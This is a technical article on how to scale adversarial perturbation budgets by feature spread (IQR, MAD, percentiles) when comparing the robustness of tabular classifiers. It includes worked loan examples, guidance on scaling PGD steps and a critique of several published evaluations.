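# Scaling adversarial perturbation budgets by feature spread when comparing tabular models

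## Adversarial changes to tabular data and how their size is limited

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually by a small amount, to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied such inputs mostly with images, but banks, hospitals and fraud investigators rely heavily on tables, where each row is a case and each column is a feature. A small change is harder to define in a table. Suppose a loan applicant is 34 years old and has $12,400 in the bank. If a tester lets an attacker change each value by at most 10, the age can be anything from 24 to 44, which is a large part of a working life, and the balance can be anything from $12,390 to $12,410, a difference no lender would notice.

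The effect of the rule also depends on the units used. If the bank records balances in thousands of dollars, a balance of $12,400 becomes 12.4, and the same limit of 10 now covers everything from $2,400 to $22,400. Testers can avoid this problem by setting each column's limit in proportion to the spread of its values, measured for instance by the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). But this scaling also determines how much an attacker can change each column, so it may affect which of two models appears more robust.

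### What an attack test measures

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term "evasion attack" for an attack on a model that has already been trained. The attacker changes the model's prediction for a row by modifying the row, while keeping it close to the original by some measure of distance. Poisoning attacks tamper with the training data instead.

A test of evasion needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a claim of robustness without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute, even outside security work. In the loan example that Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) use in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, the attacker wants to turn a refusal into an approval, has full access to the model, and must keep the application valid, so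 a salary cannot become negative. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, also consider a weaker attacker, who knows the features and the type of classifier but has to train a stand-in model on similar data.

Biggio and colleagues express the attacker's power as a maximum distance from the original row, and raise that distance to simulate stronger attackers. This maximum is the perturbation budget, written ε. What it allows depends on the norm, the rule for combining changes in many columns into one number. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) defines the two usual norms. L∞ is the largest change in any single column, and L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Adding 10 to both age and balance is a change of size 10 in L∞ and about 14.1 in L2. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can change every column by the full ε at once. Under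 an L2 budget of 10, an attacker who changes age by 6 can change balance by at most 8.

A model is locally robust at a row x, with true label y, if no permitted change leads to a wrong prediction. For an L∞ budget the condition is:

f(x′) = y for every x′ such that |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε in every column j

Here f(x′) is the label the model predicts for the altered row. Scholten's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, starts from a more general version, in which x′ can be any valid input that a set of allowed changes can produce. This lets a tester rule out negative salaries or forbid changes to a column.

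The condition is either true or false at a given ε. A finer measure is the minimum adversarial perturbation, ε*, the smallest budget at which some allowed change produces a wrong prediction for that row. For a linear model one can calculate it by hand. Suppose a bank approves a loan when

0.05 × age + 0.0002 × balance − 5

is positive. The applicant above scores −0.82, and let us say that refusal is the right decision. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) shows that the most damaging change under an L∞ limit moves every feature by the full ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The score therefore rises by ε × (0.05 + 0.0002), and it reaches zero when ε is about 16.3. Almost all of that rise comes from making the applicant 16 years older; the extra $16 in the account adds 0.003.

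If the balance is measured in thousands of dollars, its weight becomes 0.2 and the bank's decisions don't change. But ε* falls to 3.28, and an extra $3,280 in the account now produces four fifths of the rise. So ε* depends on the units of the columns as well as the model.

For more complicated models, a tester has to search for ε*. Scholten runs an attack at one budget, narrows the interval of candidate budgets according to whether the attack succeeds, and repeats until the interval is shorter than 0.001. Because an attack can miss a harmful change that exists, the result is an upper bound on ε*, and the model may be less robust than the result suggests.

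Robust accuracy is the share of test rows that the model still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. If the attacks were perfect, it would equal the share of rows whose ε* is greater than ε, with ε* set to zero for rows that the model misclassifies before the attack. The attack success rate leaves those rows out. A model that classifies 90 of 100 rows correctly, then misclassifies 30 of those 90 after an attack, has a robust accuracy of 60 percent and an attack success rate of one third. Djilani and colleagues instead report "robust accuracy" over rows of the positive class only, which makes it a measure of recall.

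### Why one limit suits pixels and not columns

In an ordinary 8-bit greyscale image, every pixel holds a whole number from 0 to 255 on the same brightness scale. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* uses this format to justify the L∞ limit. The file discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so there is no good reason for a classifier to respond to smaller changes, and this threshold is the same for every pixel. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) always states ε in pixel values between 0 and 255, so a budget of 8 lets each pixel change by at most 8 brightness levels.

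Using the L∞ norm to measure changes to images is still a convention. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls it a "reasonable but arbitrary choice" for images, and notes that it assigns the same size to a change in one corner pixel and to the same change in every pixel. But any arbitrariness in the choice applies equally to all pixels.

Columns in a table have no shared scale. Even two columns in dollars can have very different distributions, such as a monthly fee that hardly varies and a balance that ranges from zero to millions. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, point out that the same change matters more in a column with a narrow distribution. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, accept one L∞ tolerance for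 all features as reasonable in an experimental setting but warn that it leads to misleading conclusions on tabular data. They set each feature's permitted range according to its distribution.

Columns differ in type and in how freely an attacker can change them. An attacker can raise an age by half a year, but there is no half step between two categories of employment. He et al. treat attributes such as gender as immutable, object to changes that push an age from 20 to 120, and note that changing an age may require a matching change in an "age group" column. For malicious PDF files, Biggio et al. observe that an attacker can feasibly add content but not remove it, and that each addition can alter several features together. No choice of ε handles these restrictions, so the tester has to write them into the set of allowed changes separately.

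Human perception doesn't help much in limiting the size of changes to tabular data either. He et al. show the same attack on a photograph of a koala and on a medical record for predicting diabetes. The altered photograph looks unchanged, but anyone comparing the original and altered records can see the difference. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) concludes that imperceptibility is ill-defined for tables and may be irrelevant, and proposes limiting the attacker's cost instead.

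Even so, researchers still use a single ε, usually after some rescaling of the columns. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, applies an L∞ budget of 0.1 to processed features and describes this as a first stress test, not a complete model of what an attack would cost. At that budget, an undefended neural model's area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well it ranks positive cases, fell by 12.5 percent on one dataset and by 99.1 percent on another. These figures alone do not show how much of the gap comes from the data and the trained models, and how much from the freedom that a budget of 0.1 gives an attacker in each set of columns.

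A budget is also meaningless without its norm. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for deep learning on tables, uses an L2 budget of 0.5 and also tries 0.25, 1 and 5. In a table with 25 columns, changing every column by 0.1 gives an L2 size of exactly 0.5, so an L2 budget of 0.5 allows every change that an L∞ budget of 0.1 does. But it also lets the attacker change a single column by 0.5, five times the L∞ limit.

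### The models under comparison

Comparisons of tabular models usually include four families of model. The families differ in whether an attacker can get gradients from them, which measure how the model's error would change if each input value moved slightly. An attacker with useful gradients knows which way to change the value in each column.

Linear models, such as logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, so the gradient of the score is the list of weights. Scholten notes that for logistic regression, a single gradient step finds the worst possible L∞ change.

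Neural networks pass the features through several layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions. They also have gradients, which the attacker computes with the chain rule. Because the gradient varies from point to point, one step may not be enough, so the standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many steps.

Tree ensembles, such as random forests and XGBoost, combine the outputs of many decision trees, each of which compares one feature at a time with a threshold. Their output is constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide an attack. Castiglione and colleagues replace each hard threshold with a smooth curve and attack the smoothed model, which does not match the original exactly. *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes another method, running the attack against a different model that does have gradients. Djilani and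 colleagues tested nine models, and the purely gradient-based attack could run on all but XGBoost and the random forest. For those two, they report only an attack that includes a genetic search.

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are pretrained on many synthetic tables. To classify rows of a new table, the user supplies labelled rows from it as context, and the model predicts the missing labels without further training. These models are transformers, so they have gradients. Scholten ran gradient attacks on them, as did Djilani and colleagues.

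Even when a model's gradients are available, an attack that uses them can miss most of the harmful changes within the budget. On a breast cancer dataset with 142 test rows, at ε = 0.25, Scholten found that PGD succeeded on 12 rows when run directly against TabPFN. It succeeded on 39 when run against logistic regression, and about 95 percent of those altered rows also misled TabPFN.

### Two meanings of a common norm

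When a study claims to have compared models "under a common norm", it may mean that every feature had the same ε, or that every model faced the same set of allowed changes. These are separate conditions, and a study can meet either one without the other. A scale vector s, with one positive number sⱼ for each feature, makes the difference easier to see. The attacker may make any change for which

|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε × sⱼ in every column j

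A uniform budget sets every sⱼ to 1, in whatever units the data are in. A spread-scaled budget sets sⱼ to a measure of the feature's spread, such as its interquartile range. This gives the features different limits, but if the tester uses the same ε and s for every model, the attacker still has the same limits against each model.

The reverse case is more likely to mislead. Suppose a neural network takes standardised columns, where the tester has subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, while a tree ensemble takes the raw ones. Unscaled inputs are common in tree ensembles, and Castiglione and colleagues mention this as a reason why a single tolerance is especially risky for trees. If the balance has a standard deviation of $8,000 and the tester applies an L∞ budget of 0.5 to each model's own inputs, the attacker may move the balance by $4,000 against the network but only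 50 cents against the trees, even though every feature has the same ε in both tests. The trees will probably look far more robust on this feature, but the result doesn't show which model a real applicant could fool more easily.

Calling a budget "uniform" is ambiguous unless the units are given. Scholten standardises the features and uses the same ε for every feature and model. This budget is uniform in standardised units, but in the original units it is proportional to each feature's standard deviation.

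To rank models, a tester must apply the same limits on changes to all of them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes the general point that attack success rates are not directly comparable across threat models. The threat model includes both the size of the allowed change and any restrictions on particular columns. If a tester freezes the age column for one model but lets the attacker alter it for another, the models can't be compared fairly, even if ε is the same for both. The attack methods can differ, such as a genetic search for trees and gradients for networks, provided that both search the same set of changes. However, one attack may search that set less thoroughly than the other, and a weak search can make a model look robust just as a small budget can.

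## Choosing a measure of spread for each feature

A scale vector sets how far an attacker may move each column relative to the others. If a tester doubles every sⱼ and halves ε, the set of allowed changes stays the same, so only the ratios between the scales matter. If every column were normally distributed, a tester could switch from standard deviations to IQRs, adjust ε, and run the same test. But real tables mix symmetric columns with skewed ones and columns that are mostly zeros, so the choice of measure changes the test.

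### Four measures and their sensitivity to outliers

For a column with values x₁ to xₙ, the four usual measures are:

- range = largest value − smallest value
- standard deviation = √(Σ(xᵢ − mean)² / n)
- IQR = 75th percentile − 25th percentile
- MAD = median of |xᵢ − median|

The range depends on only two rows, so a single typing error can multiply it by a thousand. The standard deviation uses every row, but it squares the distances from the mean, and one extreme value can still make it arbitrarily large. The IQR and the MAD do not depend on how far away the extreme values are.

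A measure's breakdown point is the smallest share of rows that, if corrupted, can make the measure arbitrarily large. One row is enough for the range and the standard deviation, so their breakdown point is practically zero in a large table. It is 25 percent for the IQR, because it takes a quarter of the rows to move the 75th percentile arbitrarily far, and 50 percent for the MAD.

de Amorim, Cavalcanti and Cruz (2022), in *The choice of scaling technique matters for classification performance*, illustrate the effect of outliers with a column of 1,000 values. Of these, 975 come from a normal distribution with mean 50 and variance 4, and the other 25 come from one with mean 100. By calculation, the outliers raise the standard deviation from 2 to about 8 and the range from about 13 to about 60, while the IQR and the MAD grow by about 3 percent. Under a budget of half a standard deviation, an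 attacker could therefore move an ordinary row in this column by 4 units instead of 1, because of 25 rows that have nothing to do with it.

De Amorim and colleagues studied how scaling a model's inputs affects its performance, and did not examine attacks. Across 20 classification algorithms and 82 datasets, the performance gap between the best and worst scaling techniques was statistically significant in most cases. A tester who rescales a model's inputs to change the budget may therefore end up with a different model too. It is safer to leave the inputs alone and change only s.

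### The same budget in two columns

A skewed column can have the same effect as outliers even when every value in it is correct. Suppose a table has 10,000 rows and two columns, one standard normal and the other log-normal, meaning that its logarithm is standard normal. Half of the log-normal values are below 1, but the largest is typically about 45.

| Measure | Breakdown point | Normal column | Log-normal column | Ratio |
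|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0 | 7.6 | 45 | 5.9 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 1.00 | 2.16 | 2.2 |
| IQR | 25% | 1.349 | 1.45 | 1.1 |
| MAD | 50% | 0.674 | 0.60 | 0.9 |

The ratio is how far the attacker may move the log-normal column divided by how far they may move the normal one. It is nearly 6 if the tester scales by the range and slightly below 1 if they scale by the MAD. The range also depends on the number of rows in the table. With a million rows, its ratio would be about 13, while the ratios for the other measures would hardly change.

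If the budget is 10 percent of each column's range, the attacker can move the normal column by 0.76, or 0.56 IQRs, and the log-normal column by 4.5, or 3.1 IQRs. These steps take a row from the median to the 78th percentile in the normal column and to the 96th in the log-normal column. The test is therefore much harsher for a model that relies on the log-normal column than for one that relies on the normal column, even though ε and s are the same for both.

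The measures also differ in size, so an ε stated in one can't be carried over to another. In a normal column, the IQR is 1.349 standard deviations and twice the MAD, so a budget of 0.5 IQRs equals 0.67 standard deviations, or one MAD. scikit-learn's *RobustScaler*, which subtracts a column's median and divides by its IQR, has an option that corrects for the factor of 1.349, so that a normal column has variance 1 after scaling. This makes ε easier to read as a number of standard deviations, but only for roughly normal columns. In the log-normal column, the corrected scale is 1.08, half the true standard deviation.

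### Limiting the change in percentile

Castiglione and colleagues do without a scale vector and limit how far a value may move in the column's ranking. Let Fⱼ(x) be the share of rows whose value in column j is at most x, and let Fⱼ⁻¹ be the reverse lookup, from a percentile to a value. The attacker may choose any new value between

Fⱼ⁻¹(Fⱼ(xⱼ) − ε) and Fⱼ⁻¹(Fⱼ(xⱼ) + ε)

With ε = 0.2, a value at the median can move anywhere between the 30th and 70th percentiles. Fⱼ is estimated by sorting the column's training values and interpolating linearly between neighbours. The formula is undefined when the percentile would fall below 0 or above 100, so a tester has to stop at the column's smallest or largest training value.

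With a percentile budget, the size of the step depends on the row. In the log-normal column, ε = 0.2 lets a row at the median move from 1.00 to anywhere between 0.59 and 1.69, while a row at the 75th percentile can move from 1.96 to anywhere between 1.13 and 5.18. An IQR budget gives every row the same step, which at ε = 0.5 is 0.73 in either direction. A step up of 0.73 crosses 21 percentiles from the median but only 3 from the 90th percentile. A step down of 0.73 would take a row at the 10th percentile from 0.28 to −0.45, although a log-normal column has no negative values. The tester has to rule out such values separately, whereas a percentile budget keeps every value within the range of the training data.

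Percentile budgets are sensitive to outliers at the top of a column. At ε = 0.2, every row in the top fifth can rise to the column's largest value in the training data, so one wrong entry can set the upper limit for all of them. In the log-normal column, for example, a value of 3.60 could rise to 45.

A percentile budget has the advantage that it survives any increasing transformation of a column. Suppose an analyst replaces x with z = h(x), where h is strictly increasing, such as a logarithm. The rows keep their order, so each row keeps its percentile. If G is the new ranking function, then G(h(x)) = F(x), and the value at any percentile p becomes h(F⁻¹(p)). The new limits are therefore

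G⁻¹(G(z) ± ε) = h(F⁻¹(F(x) ± ε))

which are the old limits after the same transformation. The attacker can reach exactly the same set of rows as before. With a finite sample this is exact only at values that occur in the data, because a curved h bends the straight lines between them.

An IQR budget allows the same perturbations after a change of unit or origin, such as from dollars to thousands of dollars or from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not after other transformations. If z = a + bx, with b positive, the IQR and any change in x are both multiplied by b. Taking logarithms, however, changes which perturbations are allowed. The logarithm of the log-normal column has an IQR of 1.349, so with ε = 0.5 the attacker may add or subtract up to 0.674 on the log scale, which multiplies or divides the original value by up to 1.96. A value of 10 could then move anywhere between 5.1 and 19.6, but only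 between 9.3 and 10.7 if the tester computes the IQR before taking logarithms. The range, the standard deviation and the MAD have the same limitation.

This matters even when the transformation makes no difference to the model. Decision trees depend on the order of values in a column, so an ensemble trained on log balances will make practically the same decisions as one trained on the balances themselves. Under IQR budgets, the two could still get quite different robustness scores. Testers who use IQR scaling in a comparison therefore have to state whether they computed the IQR before or after any such transformation.

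Castiglione and colleagues ran their attack at ε = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.2, the version that follows every path through the trees cut a random forest's accuracy from 95.4 to 7.4 percent on a breast cancer dataset, and from 71.9 to 44.8 percent on German credit data. These budgets are large. At 0.5, a row at the median can take any value in the column's training range. The experiments don't compare the percentile limit with any other scale, so they can't show how much the results depend on it.

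### Precedents in explanation and testing software

Weighting by spread also appears in work on explaining decisions. A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant what small change to the application would have led to an approval, and the search for one is close to the search for an adversarial example. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, propose measuring the size of the change as

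d(x, x′) = Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

Dividing each change by the MAD has the same effect as putting the MAD in the scale vector: a column whose MAD is twice as large can move twice as far and add the same amount to the total. But because the changes are summed across columns, an attacker with a total of 1 could move one column by one MAD or two columns by half a MAD each, whereas an L∞ budget of 1 would allow a full MAD in every column. Wachter and colleagues prefer the MAD to the standard deviation because outliers affect it less, and they prefer a sum of absolute changes because it tends to alter only a few columns, which makes the explanation easier to follow. They present the formula as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task.

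They also show how much the scale can matter. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and a predicted result of 0.54, where 0 is the average. The researchers then searched for the smallest change that would bring the prediction down to 0:

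| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, no scaling | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

Without scaling, the search made nearly all of the change to the grade average, because grades have a much narrower range than exam scores, and the resulting average was impossible. With scaling, most of the change was to the exam score. The model and the student were the same each time, so this difference came from the distance measure alone. The experiment covers only one model, so it can't show whether scaling would alter a ranking of models. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the MAD, because the version that used it also replaced squared changes with absolute ones. The printed formula for the standard-deviation version divides each squared change by the standard deviation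 rather than by its square, which would leave the distance partly dependent on units.

The DiCE library later adopted the MAD weighting. By default, it divides changes in numeric columns by their MAD in the training data. Its documentation, *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations*, justifies this by treating the MAD as a sign of how easily a feature can change, but a wide spread of ages across customers doesn't make it easier for one customer to change their age.

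*RIME Adversarial*, Robust Intelligence's documentation for a commercial testing product, describes two L∞ limits for attacks on tabular data. One is a share of the column's range, as in the two-column example above. The other is a "quantile range" with a maximum ε of 0.5, which the documentation explains in terms of deviations above and below the 50th percentile. This could mean a percentile budget centred on each row, like that of Castiglione and colleagues. It could also mean a fixed step measured outward from the column's median, in which case ε = 0.25 would give something close to an IQR budget. The documentation gives no formula that would settle which is meant, so anyone reporting results from this option should check how far each row can move.

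A scale can also differ by direction. In *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes (2026) shift the mean of a whole column and measure how a model's predictions change. The largest upward shift is the distance from the mean to the 95th percentile, and the largest downward shift is the distance from the mean to the 5th. For the log-normal column, these would be 3.5 and 1.5. Their method tests changes in a population rather than attacks on single rows, but a tester could use the same idea for skewed columns. It requires a second number for every column and is more sensitive to extreme values than the IQR.

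### Columns where most values are identical

A spread-scaled budget fails when the measured spread is zero. Suppose 80 percent of a bank's customers have no capital gains. The 25th and 75th percentiles are both zero, so the interquartile range is zero and the attacker can't change the feature at all. Yet the other customers may have gains of up to $100,000, and the model may rely heavily on this feature.

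The IQR is zero when the 25th and 75th percentiles are the same value. If that value is the lowest in the column, as zero is for capital gains, about 75 percent of the rows must share it for this to happen. The MAD is zero when more than half of the rows share a value. So although the MAD resists outliers better than the IQR, it becomes unusable at a lower share of zeros in columns like capital gains.

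Software can hide the problem. In the July 2026 version of scikit-learn's *sklearn/preprocessing/_data.py*, RobustScaler computes each column's IQR and passes it to a helper function that replaces any IQR very close to zero with 1, without warning. An older copy of the file, which credits Gramfort, Blondel and colleagues, contains the same helper. The helper prevents division by zero in nearly constant columns. This does little harm when preparing inputs for a model, since dividing by 1 leaves the column's spread unchanged.

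If a tester uses the stored scales as s, the capital gains column has a budget in raw units. With ε = 0.5, the attacker may change the gains by 50 cents if the column is in dollars, or by $500 if it is in thousands of dollars. In a column of proportions between 0 and 1, the same replacement lets the attacker cross half of the possible range. If the tester has also turned on the correction for normal columns, the stored scale is 0.74 instead of 1. The scikit-learn documentation describes the stored scales as interquartile ranges and doesn't mention the replacement, but DiCE checks its MAD values and issues warnings. A tester who uses RobustScaler should also compute the IQRs directly and list the columns where the IQR is zero before running any attack.

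There are several ways to deal with such a column:

- Freeze it. This is simple and easy to report, but the test then reveals nothing about the column, and a model that depends on it will look more robust than it is.
- Use a wider pair of percentiles. The distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile is zero only if one value fills that whole stretch. But its breakdown point is 5 percent instead of 25, and in a normal column it is 2.4 times the IQR. A tester who widens only the problem columns should divide by 2.4, or else use the wider pair everywhere.
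- Compute the IQR from the non-zero rows. The budget then reflects how much gains vary among people who have any. But it also lets a customer with no gains acquire thousands of dollars of them, which is a different kind of change from a small adjustment, so the tester needs a separate rule for rows that start at zero.

A percentile budget doesn't avoid the problem. Customers with no gains occupy every percentile from 0 to 80, so the tester has to choose which one to assign them. At ε = 0.1, a row assigned to the 80th percentile can move to the 90th and acquire gains, but the same row assigned to the 40th can reach at most the 50th, where gains are still zero.

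### Whole numbers and categories

Suppose the number of dependants has an IQR of 2. With ε = 0.3, the attacker may change it by up to 0.6, but the number must stay whole. If the tester rounds the limit down, the attacker can't change the feature at all until ε reaches 0.5, when a change of 1 becomes possible. Robust accuracy may drop sharply at that point because of the rounding rather than the model. The tester can instead always allow a change of at least 1, but at small values of ε this gives the attacker more freedom than the stated budget allows. Rounding the altered value to the nearest whole number after the attack has the same effect and is easier to overlook.

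The IQR of a count column, such as number of dependants, changes in jumps. If 24 percent of customers have two or more dependants, the 75th percentile is at most 1, but if 26 percent do, it is at least 2. When the 25th percentile is zero, this small difference between two samples can double the column's budget.

Categorical features have no spread. If an analyst stores six types of employment as the numbers 1 to 6, a program can compute an IQR from them, but renumbering the types would change the result. It is better to leave these columns out of the scale vector and limit them separately, for instance by allowing at most one change of category per row. The test then has two budgets, and because there is no natural way to convert one into the other, the tester has to report results for combinations of the two.

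Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with race, which their data recorded as 0 or 1. Their search returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −0.4, so they ran it once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. This works well for one column, but each extra column with two values doubles the number of searches, so ten such columns would need 1,024. Their distance formula also divides by the MAD, which is zero for these columns unless zeros and ones are exactly equally common. They give no rule for handling a MAD of zero.

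### Which rows to measure

A tester should compute the scale once, from the training data, and use the same numbers for every model. The scikit-learn documentation for *sklearn.preprocessing.robust_scale* warns against scaling the full dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, because information from the test rows then leaks into training and biases the evaluation. If the budget is based on test rows, the same ε also allows different changes for each new test sample.

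Estimates of spread can be noticeably off in small samples. Scholten's breast cancer test set had 142 rows. In a normally distributed column of that size, the IQR is typically off by about 10 percent and the standard deviation by about 6 percent. With 10,000 rows, both errors are close to 1 percent. The IQR resists outliers but is less precise, which is another reason to estimate it from the larger training set. However, training data may be out of date. If customers' balances have spread out since the bank collected the data, the budget will be too small for current applicants. The tester can compute a new scale from recent data, but the new results won't be comparable with the old ones at the same ε.

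The training data may also mix very different groups. For example, a bank's personal customers might have balances around $5,000, with an IQR of $4,000, while its business customers have balances around $200,000, with an IQR of $40,000. If both groups are normally distributed and businesses make up 20 percent of the rows, the IQR of the whole column is about $6,000. If they make up 30 percent, the 75th percentile is a business balance and the IQR rises to about $167,000. At ε = 0.1, the attacker could then move a personal customer's balance by $16,700 instead of $600. The IQR has a breakdown point of 25 percent, so it can rise this sharply once a group with much higher values exceeds a quarter of the rows, even if every value is correct.

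The tester can avoid this by computing a separate scale for each group. Each estimate then uses fewer rows, and the tester has to judge how to choose the groups. The tester must also stop the attacker from changing the column that defines the groups, because an attacker who could relabel a personal customer as a business would get ten times the budget.

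## Running an attack within a scaled budget

Most attack software takes a single ε and applies it to every input column. A tester can still use it with a scaled budget, by first dividing each feature by its scale, so that uⱼ = xⱼ / sⱼ. The condition |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε × sⱼ then becomes

|u′ⱼ − uⱼ| ≤ ε in every column j

which is an ordinary L∞ budget. In the original units, the allowed rows fill a box centred on x, and its side in column j has length 2 × ε × sⱼ. The model itself doesn't change. The tester gives the software the row u, along with a function that multiplies each column by sⱼ before passing the row to the model. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) describes the same geometry as a weighted norm, in which feature j has weight Ωⱼⱼ and may move by ε / Ωⱼⱼ. The scale is therefore one divided by the weight.

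In the loan example, suppose the IQR is 20 years for age and $10,000 for balance. The score then rises by ε × (0.05 × 20 + 0.0002 × 10,000), or 3ε, and the applicant needs 0.82 more points, so ε* is 0.273. The attacker adds 5.5 years to the applicant's age and $2,730 to the balance. Recording balances in thousands of dollars no longer affects ε*, because it divides the IQR by 1,000 and multiplies the weight by 1,000.

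### Projected gradient descent with scales

PGD alternates between a step and a correction. Let gⱼ be the gradient of the model's loss with respect to feature j in its original units, and let α be the step size, measured in the same units as ε. Each round has two parts:

1. Add α × sⱼ × sign(gⱼ) to the current value of feature j.
2. If the result is below xⱼ − ε × sⱼ or above xⱼ + ε × sⱼ, move it back to the nearer limit. Do the same with the lowest and highest valid values of the column.

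The scale affects the length of the step but not its direction. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to uⱼ is sⱼ × gⱼ, which has the same sign as gⱼ because sⱼ is positive.

Scaling the limits but not the step makes the attack much weaker. At ε = 0.1, the balance may move by $1,000, but ten unscaled steps with α = 0.01 move it by only 10 cents. A model that relies on the balance would look robust because the attack barely changed the balance.

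With an L2 budget, the direction changes too. The condition is

Σⱼ ((x′ⱼ − xⱼ) / sⱼ)² ≤ ε²

and the steepest direction in the scaled coordinates is proportional to sⱼ × gⱼ. Converting the step back to the original units multiplies it by sⱼ again, so feature j moves by

α × sⱼ² × gⱼ / √(Σₖ (sₖ × gₖ)²)

If the total change is then too large, the tester shrinks it by the same factor in every column until it fits.

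For the loan applicant, if the attack aims to raise the score, sⱼ × gⱼ is 1 for age and 2 for balance. The smallest L2 budget that succeeds is 0.82 / √5, or 0.367, and the attacker adds 3.3 years and $3,280. If the attacker follows the unscaled gradient and shrinks the result to fit the same budget, nearly all of the change goes into age. The applicant becomes 7.3 years older and the score rises by 0.37, less than half of the required 0.82. More steps won't help, because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere.

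A budget on the sum of absolute changes needs its own method for moving an over-budget row to the nearest allowed one. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* adapts a method that sorts the weighted changes, and gives increases and decreases in the same feature different weights.

### Converting a budget between preprocessing schemes

If a tester attacks each model in its own input space, the same ε can allow different changes even when no model takes raw values, because the models may divide the columns by different things. If a model's preprocessing subtracts a constant from column j and divides by dⱼ, the correct limit in that model's inputs is

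ε × sⱼ / dⱼ

In a normally distributed column, the IQR is 1.349 standard deviations, so a budget of 0.1 IQRs is 0.135 in standardised inputs. The table applies the formula to an illustrative column of 10,000 normally distributed balances with a standard deviation of $8,000. The table's last column shows the result if the tester skips the conversion.

| Model's input | Limit equal to 0.1 IQRs | Change allowed by ε = 0.1 without conversion |
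|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 1,079 | $0.10 |
| Divided by standard deviation | 0.135 | $800 |
| Divided by IQR | 0.100 | $1,079 |
| Divided by range | 0.018 | $6,080 |

Without conversion, the attacker can move the balance 7.6 times as far against a model with range-scaled inputs as against one with standardised inputs. The second model could look more robust for this reason alone.

The tester needs a separate limit for each column, because multiplying ε by 1.349 for the whole table would give some columns the wrong limit. In the log-normal column from the previous section, 0.1 IQRs is only 0.067 standard deviations, so a limit of 0.135 would be twice as large as intended.

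For a nonlinear transformation, the tester has to convert both ends of the allowed interval. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) converts in the other direction, setting the budget on standardised logarithms of network traffic data and translating it into raw units to check its size. A step of ε multiplies 1 + |x| by exp(ε × σ), where σ is the feature's standard deviation on the log scale. At ε = 0.2, the factor for the median feature is 1.9, so a value of 999 could move anywhere between about 525 and 1,899. Zaro uses the same intervals for two tree ensembles and two neural networks, and varies only the method of searching them.

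If the preprocessing mixes columns, as principal component analysis does, the box of allowed perturbations becomes tilted in the model's inputs, and separate limits on each input can't describe it. It is usually simplest to treat the preprocessing as part of the model and always attack the original table. Gradient attacks then need preprocessing steps with useful gradients, which subtraction, division and logarithms have but binning doesn't.

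### Steps too short to use the budget

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) report in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* that, on standardised cybersecurity data, PGD did less damage to a small neural network than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This is odd because FGSM takes a single step of the full ε, while PGD can repeat and refine that step, so it should normally do at least as well.

To find the cause, they ran PGD for ten steps with five different values of α, at budgets from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations. They summarise each attack with a Robustness Index, the model's average accuracy over those budgets, so a lower index means a stronger attack. These are their results on UNSW-NB15, a network intrusion dataset, with the distance that ten steps can cover added:

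| Attack | Maximum distance before clipping | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | 0.713 |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD outperforms FGSM only when ten steps can cover the largest budget. Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that the step size caused the anomaly. The table supports this conclusion, although each result comes from a single run.

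Their explanation of the mechanism is wrong, however. Ten PGD steps with α = 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10. At ε = 0.033, four steps in the same direction reach the edge, and clipping keeps the feature there. At ε = 0.30, the attack can cover only a third of the distance. The default attack was therefore too short for six of the ten budgets they tested, all above 0.10. They argue instead that the attack falls short at small budgets, because ten steps would overshoot a limit of 0.033 and clipping would stop the attack from reaching the edge, and that at ε = 0.30 ten steps add up to exactly ε.

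The same arithmetic applies in any units, although they describe the problem as specific to standardised tables. They advise setting the step size α to ε divided by the number of steps. With that setting, a feature reaches the edge of its budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. If one step in ten goes backwards, the feature ends at 0.8ε, so doubling the step size is safer.

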